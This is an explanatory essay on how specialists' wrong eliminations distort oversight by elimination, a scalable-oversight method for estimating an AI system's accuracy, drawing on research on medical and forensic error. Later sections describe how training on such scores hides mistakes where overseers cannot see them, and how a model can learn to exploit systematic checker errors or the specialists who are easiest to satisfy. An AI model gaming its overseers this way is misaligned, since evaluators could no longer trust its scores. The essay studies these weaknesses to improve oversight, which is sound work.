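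|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding fingerprints | 7.5% | 0.6% | 0.85% |
| Breast MRI | 20% | 4% | 9% |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 67% | 45% | 54% |

Fingerprint examiners' errors were close to independent, which fits the evidence that many are lapses. Radiologists' errors overlapped more, presumably because some tumours barely show on the image. False alarms also rose when suspicion from either reader was enough to flag a case, from 12% to 19% for breast MRI and from 8% to 13% for lung cancer.

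Readers can easily lose their independence by conferring. When the radiologists in the lung cancer study read the X-rays and agreed on a verdict together, they missed 63% of the cancers, hardly better than one radiologist alone. Double reading also takes a lot of time. Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate from Norway that reading a third of all scans twice took up 20 to 25% of radiologists' working hours.

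### When a majority helps

If a group must settle on one answer, it can take a vote. Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues (2017), in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine*, tested this with 285 medical students, who each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness by choosing from a list of about 20 diagnoses. Working alone, the students were right 55% of the time on average. A computer then put them into thousands of imaginary groups. Taking the more confident of two answers raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and taking the most common of five answers raised it by 22 points.

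Voting helped even on the hardest case, which only 36% of students got right. With 20 options, the wrong answers were scattered, so the right one could still get the most votes. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If five people each have a 36% chance of being right about whether a case is heart disease, and they vote independently, the majority will be right only 25% of the time. So when the question is just "is it in this field?", voting makes things worse for an atypical case that misleads most experts.

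The six patients had textbook symptoms, and experienced doctors got 94% of them right, so the experiment can't show how voting works on atypical cases. Other studies suggest that the benefit isn't limited to students. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that combining independent mammogram readings caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than relying on a single radiologist. Barnett and colleagues found that groups of non-specialists beat individual specialists on cases from the specialists' own fields, though the specialists on their online platform were barely better than outsiders to begin with.

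Majority voting can't correct an error that most experts share. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) had 187 pathologists grade skin samples of moles and melanomas from harmless to dangerous, and compared their grades with those agreed by three experts. A single pathologist graded the sample too low, the nearest equivalent of a wrong "no", in 41.6% of cases and too high in 6.3%. When a second pathologist read every sample and a third settled disagreements, the share graded too high fell to 3.1%, but the share graded too low was almost unchanged at 41.7%. The low grades persisted because most pathologists tended to grade the same samples too low.

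Expertise made more difference than the number of opinions. When general pathologists gave second and third opinions on a general pathologist's reading, the share of samples graded too low went from 46.7% to 47.1%. When skin specialists gave those opinions, it fell to 37.4%. A single skin specialist graded 34.0% too low. These rates are far higher than in ordinary practice because the researchers chose many borderline samples. Also, grading a sample one step too low doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

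### Specialists around one table

In medicine, specialists in a group usually have different evidence as well as different training. *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia* examined 27 people whose doctors had recorded severe COVID-19 pneumonia as the main cause of death. An autopsy of the whole lungs established the correct diagnosis in each case. Specialists then diagnosed the cases again, first separately and then together.

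| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original doctors, not lung specialists | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |
| Pulmonologists | 20 of 27 (74.1%) |
| Radiologists | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| Pulmonologists and radiologists | 21 of 26 (80.8%) |
| Pathologists | 25 of 27 (92.6%) |
| All three | 25 of 26 (96.2%) |

The pulmonologists and the radiologists were each far more accurate than the original doctors, even before conferring. Most of the further gain from combining specialists came from the pathologists, who had a piece of the same lungs that were later used to determine the correct answer. Taking a piece that size from a living patient who can hardly breathe would be dangerous. Without the pathologists, discussion added little, since the pulmonologists and radiologists together got just one more case right than the radiologists alone.

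The original doctors' 40.7% also understates how well they did. Only two of the 27 patients turned out not to have COVID-19 pneumonia. In the other 14 cases counted as wrong, the patient had COVID-19 pneumonia and another disease, such as bacterial pneumonia or cancer, that the recorded diagnosis left out.

The individual cases show how a team's "no" can be wrong. The pulmonologists ruled out COVID-19 pneumonia in four patients, three of whom had it. In one of these three, the radiologists independently made the same mistake, which was discovered only from the lung tissue. In another, the radiologists thought COVID-19 pneumonia was probable, but the full team agreed with the pulmonologists and pathologists, who had both ruled it out. This was the full team's only error. The tissue sample had shown none of the typical damage, so the best evidence was misleading. The study included only 27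 patients from one hospital, so these cases can't establish how often such errors occur.

Scott and Campbell recommend this kind of consultation because they think specialists tend to fix on an early idea and reason within their own field. It could help the patient whom four specialists have each cleared. A cardiologist who learns that the other three found nothing has a reason to look at the heart again, but she has to be willing to reconsider her own "no".

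### A second reading by a subspecialist

Large hospitals often ask a radiologist who specialises in one part of the body to reread scans from elsewhere. Geijer and Geijer found that these second readings changed many reports. In a few studies, researchers could check which reader was right. The table adds figures from *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* and from *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations*, which summarises earlier research.

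| Scans | How often the second reading differed | Second reader right, where the truth was known |
|---|---|---|
| Brain and spine | 7.7%, clinically important | 84% |
| Children | 22%, major | 90% |
| Patients referred to cancer surgeons | 41% | 94% |
| Head and neck cancer | 56%, change of cancer stage | 93% of surgical cases |

The second reader was usually right. If the 84% holds for all the brain and spine scans, second readings improved about 6.5 of every 100 reports. In about 1.2 of every 100, the second reader was no better or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The benefit depends heavily on the scans. When neuroradiologists reread 1,081 emergency head scans, they found clinically significant errors in only 0.4%, and the researchers called the practice inefficient.

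Most of these studies count every kind of change, including false alarms that the second reader removed. Breast imaging studies measure missed disease more directly. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites two studies in which second readings led doctors to find additional cancers in 4% and 5% of patients. Those patients had gone to specialist centres, so cancer was common among them. None of these figures is a miss rate, because a tumour that both readers overlooked doesn't appear as a disagreement.

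Second readings are probably the best of these remedies for atypical cases that a subspecialist has seen before and a generalist hasn't. To save time, a hospital could request them only when the first reader has doubts. In Piepkorn and colleagues' study, pathologists wanted a second opinion on 43% of samples. Getting one only for those samples cut the overall error rate from 47.9% to 45.5%, compared with 44.8% when every sample got one. But the share graded too low barely changed under either policy, so relying on the first reader's doubts did little to reduce the errors that matter most here.

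### Leaving the question open

Some rules include an "uncertain" answer. In one European procedure for suspected heart attacks, doctors measure troponin on arrival and again an hour later. They clear patients with low, steady readings, treat those with high or rising ones, and put the rest in an "observation zone" for another blood test and perhaps a heart scan.

Hatherley and colleagues describe an early study of 872 patients, 147 of whom had a heart attack. The procedure cleared none of the 147. It put 23% of all patients, about 200 people, in the observation zone, and about 16 of them (8%) were having a heart attack. If the doctors had been forced to answer yes or no and had cleared everybody in the zone, they would have missed about 11% of the heart attacks. Avoiding those misses meant further testing for about 184 people who didn't need treatment for a heart attack.

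Later studies mostly agree, with a pooled miss rate of 0.9%. An older three-hour procedure without a defined observation zone missed 6.3%, though it also used a higher cut-off. Nearly all this evidence comes from researchers applying the procedure to stored results. In the one randomised trial of doctors using it, the miss rate was 3.4%, but that was only two of 59 events.

The observation zone works because it comes with instructions. Without them, an "I'm not sure" protects the patient little better than a "no". For example, when British family doctors left the cause of chest pain undecided, they seldom recorded a heart investigation.

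Doctors can also protect patients after a "no" by telling them which symptoms should bring them back, a practice called safety-netting. Some wrongly cleared patients may then return before they come to harm, though the number of wrong all-clears stays the same. Giving this advice takes almost no effort, but many healthy patients will also return. In the Danish cancer registry study described earlier, about ten times as many cleared patients had a second urgent referral within six months as had a cancer diagnosis.

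Safety-netting can fail for the same reason as the original judgment. If the cardiologist tells a patient to come back when the chest pain gets worse, the patient may ignore the breathlessness or nausea that is his only sign of a heart attack. A planned appointment or repeat test doesn't depend on his recognising the right symptom, so it suits atypical cases better, as long as the disease becomes easier to detect with time and doesn't kill him first.

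## How does AI oversight built on experts' eliminations work?

Oversight by elimination estimates how often an AI system is right by asking specialists only whether the answer to a question lies in their own field. A specialist who answers "no" rules out one option, and if the AI system chose that option, it made a mistake. A short formula converts the number of these mistakes into an accuracy estimate, so nobody needs to know all the right answers. The formula works if the specialists make no errors and questions are assigned to them at random. However, the published experiments took their "no" answers from answer keys, so they confirmed the arithmetic but did not test specialists' judgment.

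### Questions too broad for one expert

The wider problem is called scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The usual ways of training and testing AI systems rely on a person being able to recognise a good answer or write a program that checks it. They fail when a question spans more fields than any one person has mastered. For example, a patient's breathlessness might come from the heart, the lungs, the blood or the nerves. If an AI system diagnoses a rare blood disease, a cardiologist can't confirm it, but she may be able to rule out the heart.

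*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that choosing and training judges carefully will probably not be enough, because human judgment is fundamentally limited. It describes protocols that break a hard task into pieces that people can check. Yin and colleagues designed their protocol for tasks that don't break up easily, so they leave the question whole and divide the experts by field.

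Yin and colleagues presented the proposal at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Their slides give the examples of a doctor who says that an illness is not cardiovascular, a financial analyst who says that a company is not in her industry, and an engineer who says that a fault is not on her team's side. All three experts rule out their own field, and the protocol does not require a cardiologist to rule out a stroke, which belongs to neurology.

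### From "not mine" to an accuracy estimate

Suppose every question has K answer options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the organisers pick one of the K specialists uniformly at random, show the question only to her, and ask whether the correct answer is the one in her field. If she says "yes", they store an ordinary label, which states the correct answer, and if she says "no", they store a complementary label, which states one answer that is not correct.

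If the specialists make no mistakes, one label in K is ordinary, because the draw picks the specialist who covers the right answer one time in K. In the remaining cases, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be excluded. This holds even if some diseases are much more common than others, because the specialist is drawn without regard to the question.

Let *A* be the AI system's accuracy, and let *q* be the share of complementary-label questions on which it avoided the excluded option. When the system is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it avoids the excluded one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

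*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

and solving for *A* gives

*A* = (K − 1)*q* − (K − 2).

For example, suppose the organisers have 1,000 breathless patients and four specialists. About 250 patients will get a "yes" and 750 a "no". If the AI system is right for 80% of patients, it will be right for 600 of those 750 and wrong for 150. A third of its wrong answers, or 50, will match the option that the specialist excluded. The system therefore avoids the excluded option for 700 of the 750 patients, so *q* is 93.3%, and the formula gives 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80.

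The uncorrected 93.3% would greatly overstate the system's accuracy. A system that guessed at random would avoid the excluded option 75% of the time, which the formula correctly converts to an accuracy of 25%. The formula in effect counts each answer that a specialist has excluded as three errors, because for each one, an average of two other wrong answers went to specialists who couldn't rule them out.

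The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true accuracy over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be far off, or even negative. If the system happened to avoid the excluded option only 60% of the time, its estimated accuracy would be −20%.

The draw must also be random. Suppose the four fields are equally common and the AI system is again right 80% of the time, but always names the heart when it is wrong. If the cardiologist is busy and takes only 10% of the questions, while her colleagues take 30% each, she will see too few of these errors. The formula will then give an accuracy of 92%. Yin and colleagues warn that letting people choose which wrong option to exclude would also invalidate the formula.

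### The price in labels

A complementary label is less informative than an ordinary one. With *n*ₒ ordinary labels, the variance of the accuracy estimate is *A*(1 − *A*)/*n*ₒ. With *n*꜀ complementary labels, it is (*A* + K − 2)(1 − *A*)/*n*꜀. Setting the two equal shows how many complementary labels give the same precision:

*n*꜀ = (1 + (K − 2)/*A*) *n*ₒ.

The table gives the number of complementary labels needed to replace one ordinary label.

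| Options per question | AI accuracy 90% | AI accuracy 50% | AI accuracy 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 17 | 41 |
| 16 | 16.6 | 29 | 71 |

The number of complementary labels needed to replace one ordinary label rises with the number of options, because a complementary label exposes a wrong answer only if the randomly chosen specialist is the one whose field covers that answer. This happens for one wrong answer in three with four options, and for one in 15 with 16 options. The number needed also rises as the AI's accuracy falls, which is a drawback because nobody has ordinary labels for the hardest questions.

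However, the protocol also produces some ordinary labels, and Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds. Their simpler method takes a weighted average of the two accuracy estimates and gives more weight to the one with less variance. The best weight for the ordinary estimate is

*w* = (*A* + K − 2)*n*ₒ / [*A n*꜀ + (*A* + K − 2)*n*ₒ].

Since *A* is unknown, they use an estimate of it. If the AI system in the example was right about 205 of the 250 patients with a "yes", the ordinary labels would give an estimated accuracy of 82%, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The complementary labels give 80%, with a standard error of 2.7. The weighted average is about 81%, with a standard error of only 1.8. Their other method, maximum likelihood, finds the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable, and usually gives almost the same answer.

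Standard errors describe the typical size of an error. Yin and colleagues also prove limits on the error that hold for any number of labels, but these are much looser. For the 750 complementary labels in the example, the limit guarantees only that the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within about 12 points of the truth.

The weights also show how much the eliminations contribute. With four options and 90% accuracy, the ordinary labels get about 52% of the weight. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, they get 83%, although only one label in 16 is ordinary. When there are many fields, most of the information comes from specialists who say "yes". This is in tension with the proposal's motivation, that experts can rule out wrong answers even when they can't confirm the right one.

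To test a single AI system with fewer replies, the organisers could send each question to the specialist responsible for the option the system chose. Her "yes" or "no" would show whether the system was right, so each reply would be as informative as an ordinary label. This would take about half as many replies as the random draw if there were four options and the system was 90% accurate, and about a thirteenth as many if there were 16 options and it was 20% accurate.

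The random draw has two advantages in return. The organisers can reuse its labels to test any number of AI systems, while the cheaper design needs new replies whenever a system gives a different answer. The specialist also can't infer the system's answer from the draw, so that answer can't sway her.

### What the experiments tested

Yin and colleagues first tried the formula on four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; MedQA-USMLE, from American medical licensing exams; the science questions of GPQA; and a set of competition mathematics problems. Two small OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 nano, answered the questions. The researchers compared estimates from a few hundred labels with each model's accuracy on the full set, averaging over three runs.

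On MMLU-Pro, accuracy on the full set was 78.0%. Using 300 ordinary labels gave an estimate of 78.3%, and using 300 complementary labels gave 77.0%. But the complementary estimates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the three runs, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary ones. Combining both kinds, with K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one, gave an estimate of 78.0%.

Across all tests, the combined estimate differed from the full-set accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. It did worst on GPQA, where it gave 65.1% instead of 59.5%. GPQA had only 120 ordinary labels, which happened to include too many questions that the model got right.

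Two further tests used categories that resemble professional fields. In EDINET-Bench, a model must identify which of 16 industries a Japanese company belongs to from its financial report. The researchers used the original 496 reports and an extended set of 3,269. The Medical Abstracts data set contains summaries of medical papers sorted by type of disease. The table shows the estimated accuracies, with the average standard error in percentage points.

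| Test | Ordinary labels only | Complementary labels only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDINET-Bench | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| EDINET-Bench, extended | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical Abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

The company tests had 15 complementary labels for each ordinary label, yet estimates from the complementary labels were about twice as imprecise as those from the ordinary labels. Combining the two kinds of label reduced the standard error by only about a tenth compared with using ordinary labels alone. Complementary labels helped more on the medical abstracts, which had fewer categories and on which the model was more accurate.

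In the last experiment, Yin and colleagues used complementary labels to improve AI systems. ADAS and AFlow are programs in which a language model designs AI agents, such as a sequence of prompts that has a model draft several answers and then choose among them. The programs score each design on practice questions and use the scores to search for better designs. The usual score is accuracy against an answer key, but Yin and colleagues used scores from complementary labels instead. On GPQA, the mathematics problems and the medical abstracts, the resulting agents beat seven methods designed by people, including step-by-step reasoning and debate between models.

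This shows that complementary labels can guide a search, but not how much worse they are than full answers, because the comparison was with hand-designed methods. The scores must also have been very noisy. With one complementary label for each of GPQA's 88 practice questions, the estimated accuracy of an agent that was right 47% of the time would have a standard error of about 12 points.

The researchers ran the searches with both the raw share *q* and the corrected accuracy and reported the better result, an advantage the hand-designed methods didn't have. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% with *q* but only 42.4% with the correction. Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the correction amplifying noise, but it amplifies real differences between designs by the same factor, so both scores rank the designs in the same order. The gap is therefore probably due to chance or to how the search program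 uses the size of a score.

### The missing specialists

In all these experiments, a program generated the complementary labels from the answer key. Yin and colleagues say that collecting truly superhuman tasks would have been too expensive, and describe the company and medical tests as proofs of concept. The simulated specialists never excluded a right answer, never expressed uncertainty and always recognised a case from their own field. In the mathematics test, the options didn't belong to different fields.

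The medical test was also easier than medical practice. The researchers knew of no public medical data set whose categories matched the specialties, so they used summaries of papers. A paper on heart failure usually names the condition, but a patient who has it may complain only of tiredness.

Yin and colleagues therefore don't test the assumption that real specialists would do nearly as well. They write that specialists can often make such judgments "with high precision", and give a cardiologist and an oncologist as examples, but they don't measure any specialist's error rate. Their proof that the formula is unbiased also assumes that no specialist excludes the right answer.

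They acknowledge practical problems. Experts may give biased or uncertain answers, and their fields may overlap. The questions must be multiple-choice or convertible to that form. They suggest that debugging could qualify, with each team as one option, although real faults often lie between two components or come from the customer. Some open-ended problems don't divide into options, and sometimes even complementary labels are scarce. The method can't work if people can no longer give useful feedback or if it becomes unclear what counts as correct.

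Yin and colleagues' formula comes from complementary-label learning, a branch of machine learning, and they point to existing variants of it for handling biased and mistaken answers. That research gives some evidence about what happens when labels are biased or wrong.

### When people supply the labels

Takashi Ishida, Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues introduced complementary-label learning in 2017 to save money on labelling. Each label names a class that the image doesn't belong to. It's easier to see that a blurred photo doesn't show a cat than to decide whether it shows a ship or an aeroplane. A model trained on these labels learns to lower the probability it gives to each excluded class, and over many images it learns to identify the right class. The accuracy formula is a special case of one that Ishida and colleagues published in 2019 for training these models.

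For years, researchers tested these methods only on computer-generated labels. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, collected labels from people. They showed online workers small photos from well-known collections, each with four randomly chosen class names, and asked them to pick a name that didn't fit. They paid three cents for every ten images.

On photos from ten simple classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, 3.93% of the workers' exclusions ruled out the true class. On the three other sets, this false omission rate was between 2.8% and 5.2%. The rates look low partly because a random exclusion from ten classes would be wrong only 10% of the time. The workers made about 61% fewer errors than random choice would have, while other workers who had to name the right class for the same kind of photo made 80% fewer.

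These few errors greatly reduced accuracy. Training on ordinary labels gave 83% accuracy. One standard training method reached 64% with computer-generated labels but only 35% with the workers' labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrong labels, most of the gap disappeared. The workers also excluded some classes much more often than others, but this had little effect on accuracy once the errors were gone. A method designed to tolerate wrong labels had the lowest accuracy, at 20%.

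Their study also comes close to testing the accuracy formula with human labels. They used a general version of the formula to choose a training setting for each of ten methods, using only the workers' labels. On the ten-class photos, the resulting models were about 1 to 7 points less accurate than models whose settings the researchers had chosen with ordinary labels. This suggests that the formula is less reliable when people supply the labels, though online workers sorting photos are not specialists judging hard cases.

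Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, measured how quickly errors harm training. A model trained on ten classes of photos reached 68.5% accuracy when 2% of the exclusions were wrong, 38.7% when 5% were wrong and 7.9% when 10% were wrong. The collapse at 10% is expected, because random exclusions, which carry no information, would be wrong equally often.

They also recovered much of the lost accuracy with a program that compares each labelled photo with 2,000 photos whose true classes are known. If the photo most resembles the excluded class, the program treats the exclusion as a mistake. Removing these labels from the workers' ten-class set raised accuracy from 42% to 80%, and reusing them as ordinary labels raised it to 86%.

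Those results are somewhat optimistic, because the program recognised similar photos using a network already trained on the true labels. The repair would also be hard to apply to oversight, because it needs a trustworthy set of correct answers, which people lack on tasks that no expert can solve.

### Choosing which options to exclude

Complementary-label learning also works poorly with many classes. Excluding one class out of 100 leaves 99, so the label gives very little information about the image. Most methods stop being useful at around 20 classes. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got past this limit in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* by deliberately making the exclusions uneven.

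Their program sorts similar images into groups and picks four classes at random for each group. For each image, an AI model that can interpret images then chooses one of the group's four classes that doesn't fit. "Not a truck" might appear mainly on images from a few groups, so the label also helps narrow down the likely classes. With 100 classes, a uniformly chosen exclusion leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among 88 equally likely classes. The uneven exclusions reduce that to about 24.

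Accuracy rose from about 6% to 46% with 100 classes, and from 4% to 32% with 200. Models trained on the same AI model's attempts to name the right class reached only 36% and 17%. The method still needs about five correctly labelled images per class to learn which exclusions go with which classes. Mai and colleagues leave tests with human labellers to future work.

In a hospital, the nearest equivalent would be to send each patient to a specialist who seems relevant. This would make better use of experts' time, because a skin doctor's "no" about a breathless patient gives almost no information. But the simple accuracy formula would no longer hold, as with the busy cardiologist. The organisers could correct for this by recording each question's chance of going to each specialist and giving more weight to errors that a specialist was unlikely to see.

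Other researchers are also relaxing the assumption that exclusions are uniform. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) calls it too strong and describes a method that does without it. In *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) let each question cover several options at once, such as whether the answer is any of three given diseases. This would suit a cardiologist whose field includes more than one of the options. They derive a training formula that uses both the "yes" and the "no" answers, but they too generated the answers from known labels and leave mistaken answers to future work.

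These later studies all took their labels from online workers, an AI model or an answer key, not from specialists. AI companies also don't seem to have seriously tried this kind of oversight, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading lab using any scalable oversight protocol in production.

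## What happens to that oversight when experts wrongly rule out the right answer?

If specialists miss 10% of the cases in their own fields, oversight by elimination will rate an AI system that is right 90% of the time at about 81%. That error is easy to correct if somebody has measured the miss rate and the misses are unrelated to the AI system's mistakes. It is much harder to correct if the specialists miss only atypical cases, because an AI system that solves those cases then gets the same score as one that fails all of them. Yin and colleagues don't calculate the effect of wrong eliminations, but it follows from their formula.

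### How a few wrong eliminations lower the score

Suppose there are 4,000 patients and four specialists, and the organisers send each patient's question to one specialist at random. About 1,000 questions reach the specialist whose field contains the right answer. With a miss rate of 10%, 900 of these get a "yes" and 100 get a wrong "no". The other 3,000 questions reach specialists from the wrong fields, who all correctly say "no". Of the 3,100 eliminations, 100 (3.2%) are wrong.

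Suppose an AI system is right for 90% of patients, and its mistakes are unrelated to the specialists'. For the 3,000 patients whose specialist correctly excluded a wrong answer, the system is wrong 300 times, and a third of those answers, or 100, match the excluded option. For the 100 patients whose specialist excluded the right answer, the system gives that answer 90 times, which adds 90 matches. Each match counts as three errors in the formula, so the estimated error rate is 3 × 190/3,100, or 18.4%, and the estimated accuracy is 81.6%.

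The same steps give a general result. Let *m* be the miss rate and *e* the share of eliminations that are wrong. Then

*e* = *m*/(K − 1 + *m*).

An AI system with accuracy *A* matches a wrong elimination with probability *A* and a correct one with probability (1 − *A*)/(K − 1). It therefore matches a share *eA* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *A*)/(K − 1) of all eliminations. Multiplying this by K − 1 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average estimate:

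*A* + *e*(1 − K*A*).

With 16 fields instead of four, *e* falls to 0.7%, but the estimate for the same AI system is 81.1%, slightly worse than before. Wrong eliminations are now a smaller share of all eliminations, but the formula multiplies each match by 15 instead of three, so the two effects almost cancel. With many fields, the estimate falls short by about *m* × *A*. The size of the error therefore depends on the miss rate, and the estimate can be well off even when the false omission rate is very low.

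The table applies this to miss rates similar to those found in medicine and forensics. The AI system is right 90% of the time in every row.

| Miss rate | Similar to | Wrong eliminations, K = 4 | Estimate, K = 4 | Wrong eliminations, K = 16 | Estimate, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Scottish neurologists | 0.07% | 89.8% | 0.01% | 89.8% |
| 3% | Firearms examiners | 1.0% | 87.4% | 0.2% | 87.3% |
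| 7.5% | Fingerprint examiners, 2011 | 2.4% | 83.7% | 0.5% | 83.3% |
| 10% | Example above | 3.2% | 81.6% | 0.7% | 81.1% |
| 32% | English chest pain clinics | 9.6% | 64.9% | 2.1% | 62.0% |

Those professions measured errors in very different ways, so the table shows only the scale of the problem.

Adding fields may also raise each specialist's miss rate. Going from four fields to 16 reduces the share of a specialist's questions that fall in her own field from an average of one in four to one in 16. In the threshold model used earlier for the cardiologist, a specialist who considers misses and false alarms equally bad would respond by raising her threshold, which would increase her miss rate from 33% to 64%.

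If experts' misses are unrelated to the AI systems' mistakes, the score still ranks the systems correctly. With four fields and a 10% miss rate, systems that are right 90% and 80% of the time would score 81.6% and 72.9%, so the gap between them shrinks by about an eighth.

### Two AI systems with the same score

Specialists' misses are rarely spread evenly across cases. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 patients have atypical presentations, and every specialist rejects them, including the one whose field covers their condition. The specialists make no mistakes on the other 3,600. The miss rate is still 10%, and there are still 3,100 eliminations.

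On typical cases, an AI system that answers every case correctly never gives an answer that an expert eliminated. On the 400 atypical cases, a quarter of the eliminations fall on its correct answer, which gives 100 matches and an estimated accuracy of 90.3%. A second AI system is right about every typical case and wrong about every atypical one. A quarter of the atypical eliminations fall on its wrong answers, so it has the same number of matches and the same estimated accuracy.

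On these cases, the specialist's "no" depends only on which specialist the organisers happened to draw, so every answer has the same chance of matching it. Atypical cases never get a "yes" either, so the ordinary labels cover only typical cases, and both systems agree with all 900 of those labels.

| AI system | True accuracy | Estimate from eliminations | Accuracy on "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
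| Always right | 100% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Wrong on all atypical cases only | 90% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Wrong on 11% of typical cases only | 90% | 80.6% | 88.9% |

Combining the two kinds of label doesn't help. Yin and colleagues' weighted average gives all the weight to an estimate of 100%, because such an estimate appears to have no variance. The first two systems would both get a combined score of 100% by this method, and about 95% by the group's maximum likelihood method.

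The last two rows are more troubling. Both systems are right 90% of the time, but under oversight by elimination, the one that makes the same mistakes as the specialists scores almost ten points higher than the one that could have corrected them. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out that two models can each be 90% accurate while only one catches what the doctors miss. They argue that hospitals should therefore judge an AI tool partly by whether it fails on the same cases as their doctors.

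AI systems and doctors seem to fail on some of the same cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems got the main diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who answered was wrong too. Physicians were wrong about 43% of the time overall, so if these eight cases had been no harder for them than the rest, we would expect every physician who answered to be wrong in three or four of them at most. Eight cases are very few, but the result fits the mammography research that Amoei and colleagues cite, in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

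The overlap may come partly from the cases themselves, because some give too little evidence for anyone to reach the right answer. A language model trained on medical texts may also pick up the shortcuts that mislead doctors. But Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. Complete overlap, as in the second row, is therefore an extreme case.

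### Training on the score

When developers reward an AI system for avoiding the option that experts ruled out, how well it learns a given kind of case depends on how much more often experts rule out a wrong answer than the right one. The table shows the chances of each when there are four options.

| Specialist's miss rate on this kind of case | Chance that an elimination falls on the right answer | Chance that it falls on a particular wrong answer |
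|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 3% | 32% |
| 50% | 14% | 29% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |

If experts wrongly rule out the right answer 10% of the time, it still earns the reward much more often than any wrong answer. At 50%, that advantage is less than half as large, so the system would need many more examples to learn from it. At 100%, the labels can't teach the system to prefer the right answer, however many the developers collect. The system might still improve on atypical cases by applying what it learned from typical ones, but the score would neither reward nor measure that improvement.

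Training would then leave the remaining mistakes where specialists can't see them. Suppose an AI system starts out right on 70% of typical cases and 40% of atypical ones, and one case in ten is atypical. About 18% of its mistakes are on atypical cases. If training raises its accuracy on typical cases to 99% but doesn't change its accuracy on atypical ones, its true accuracy rises from 67% to 93%, but 87% of its remaining mistakes are now on atypical cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that if developers train AI systems that do safety research to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

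Experiments on a related kind of training suggest that random errors do limited harm. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each of the model's answers and rewards those it accepts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied how often the checker rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones. When the rate of each error was 5%, the model's score on tests of its code peaked at 0.892, and at 30% it still reached 0.869.

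Those figures understate the harm from errors. The score still peaked at 0.781 with a checker that was wrong half the time in both directions, which is no better than a coin toss. Measured from that level, 30% errors removed about a fifth of the benefit of a good checker. Most of the settings were also run only once. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view. The researchers checked that the wrong answers they added to the training data really were wrong, because right answers included by accident would have made the errors look harmless. They also note that errors in practice are often systematic.

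*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, explains why the distinction between random and systematic errors matters. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. It is systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger only systematic errors, by producing responses with those properties.

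Oversight by elimination has some protection here because the specialist never sees the AI system's answer. Hiding the answer also removes one source of evaluator bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. Even with the answer hidden, an AI system could still learn which specialists are easy to satisfy.

### Specialists who claim too many cases

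The analysis so far assumes that no specialist claims a case from another field. If specialists tend to see cases as belonging to their own specialty, as the experiment with internists suggested, some of their "yes" answers will be wrong. With many fields, even a low false alarm rate produces many wrong "yes" answers, because most questions go to a specialist from the wrong field.

Suppose there are 16 fields and 16,000 questions, and specialists have a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Specialists correctly answer "yes" to 900 of the 1,000 questions that reach the right specialist, and wrongly answer "yes" to 750 of the other 15,000. So 750 of the 1,650 "yes" answers, or 45%, are wrong. With four fields and the same error rates, 14% would be wrong.

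An AI system that is right 90% of the time would score only about 63% overall. This is the weighted average of its agreement with the "yes" labels, which would be only about 49%, and its score from the eliminations, which would be 81%, much as before. With 16 fields, each extra percentage point of false alarms adds 150 wrong "yes" labels, while each extra point of misses adds only ten wrong eliminations.

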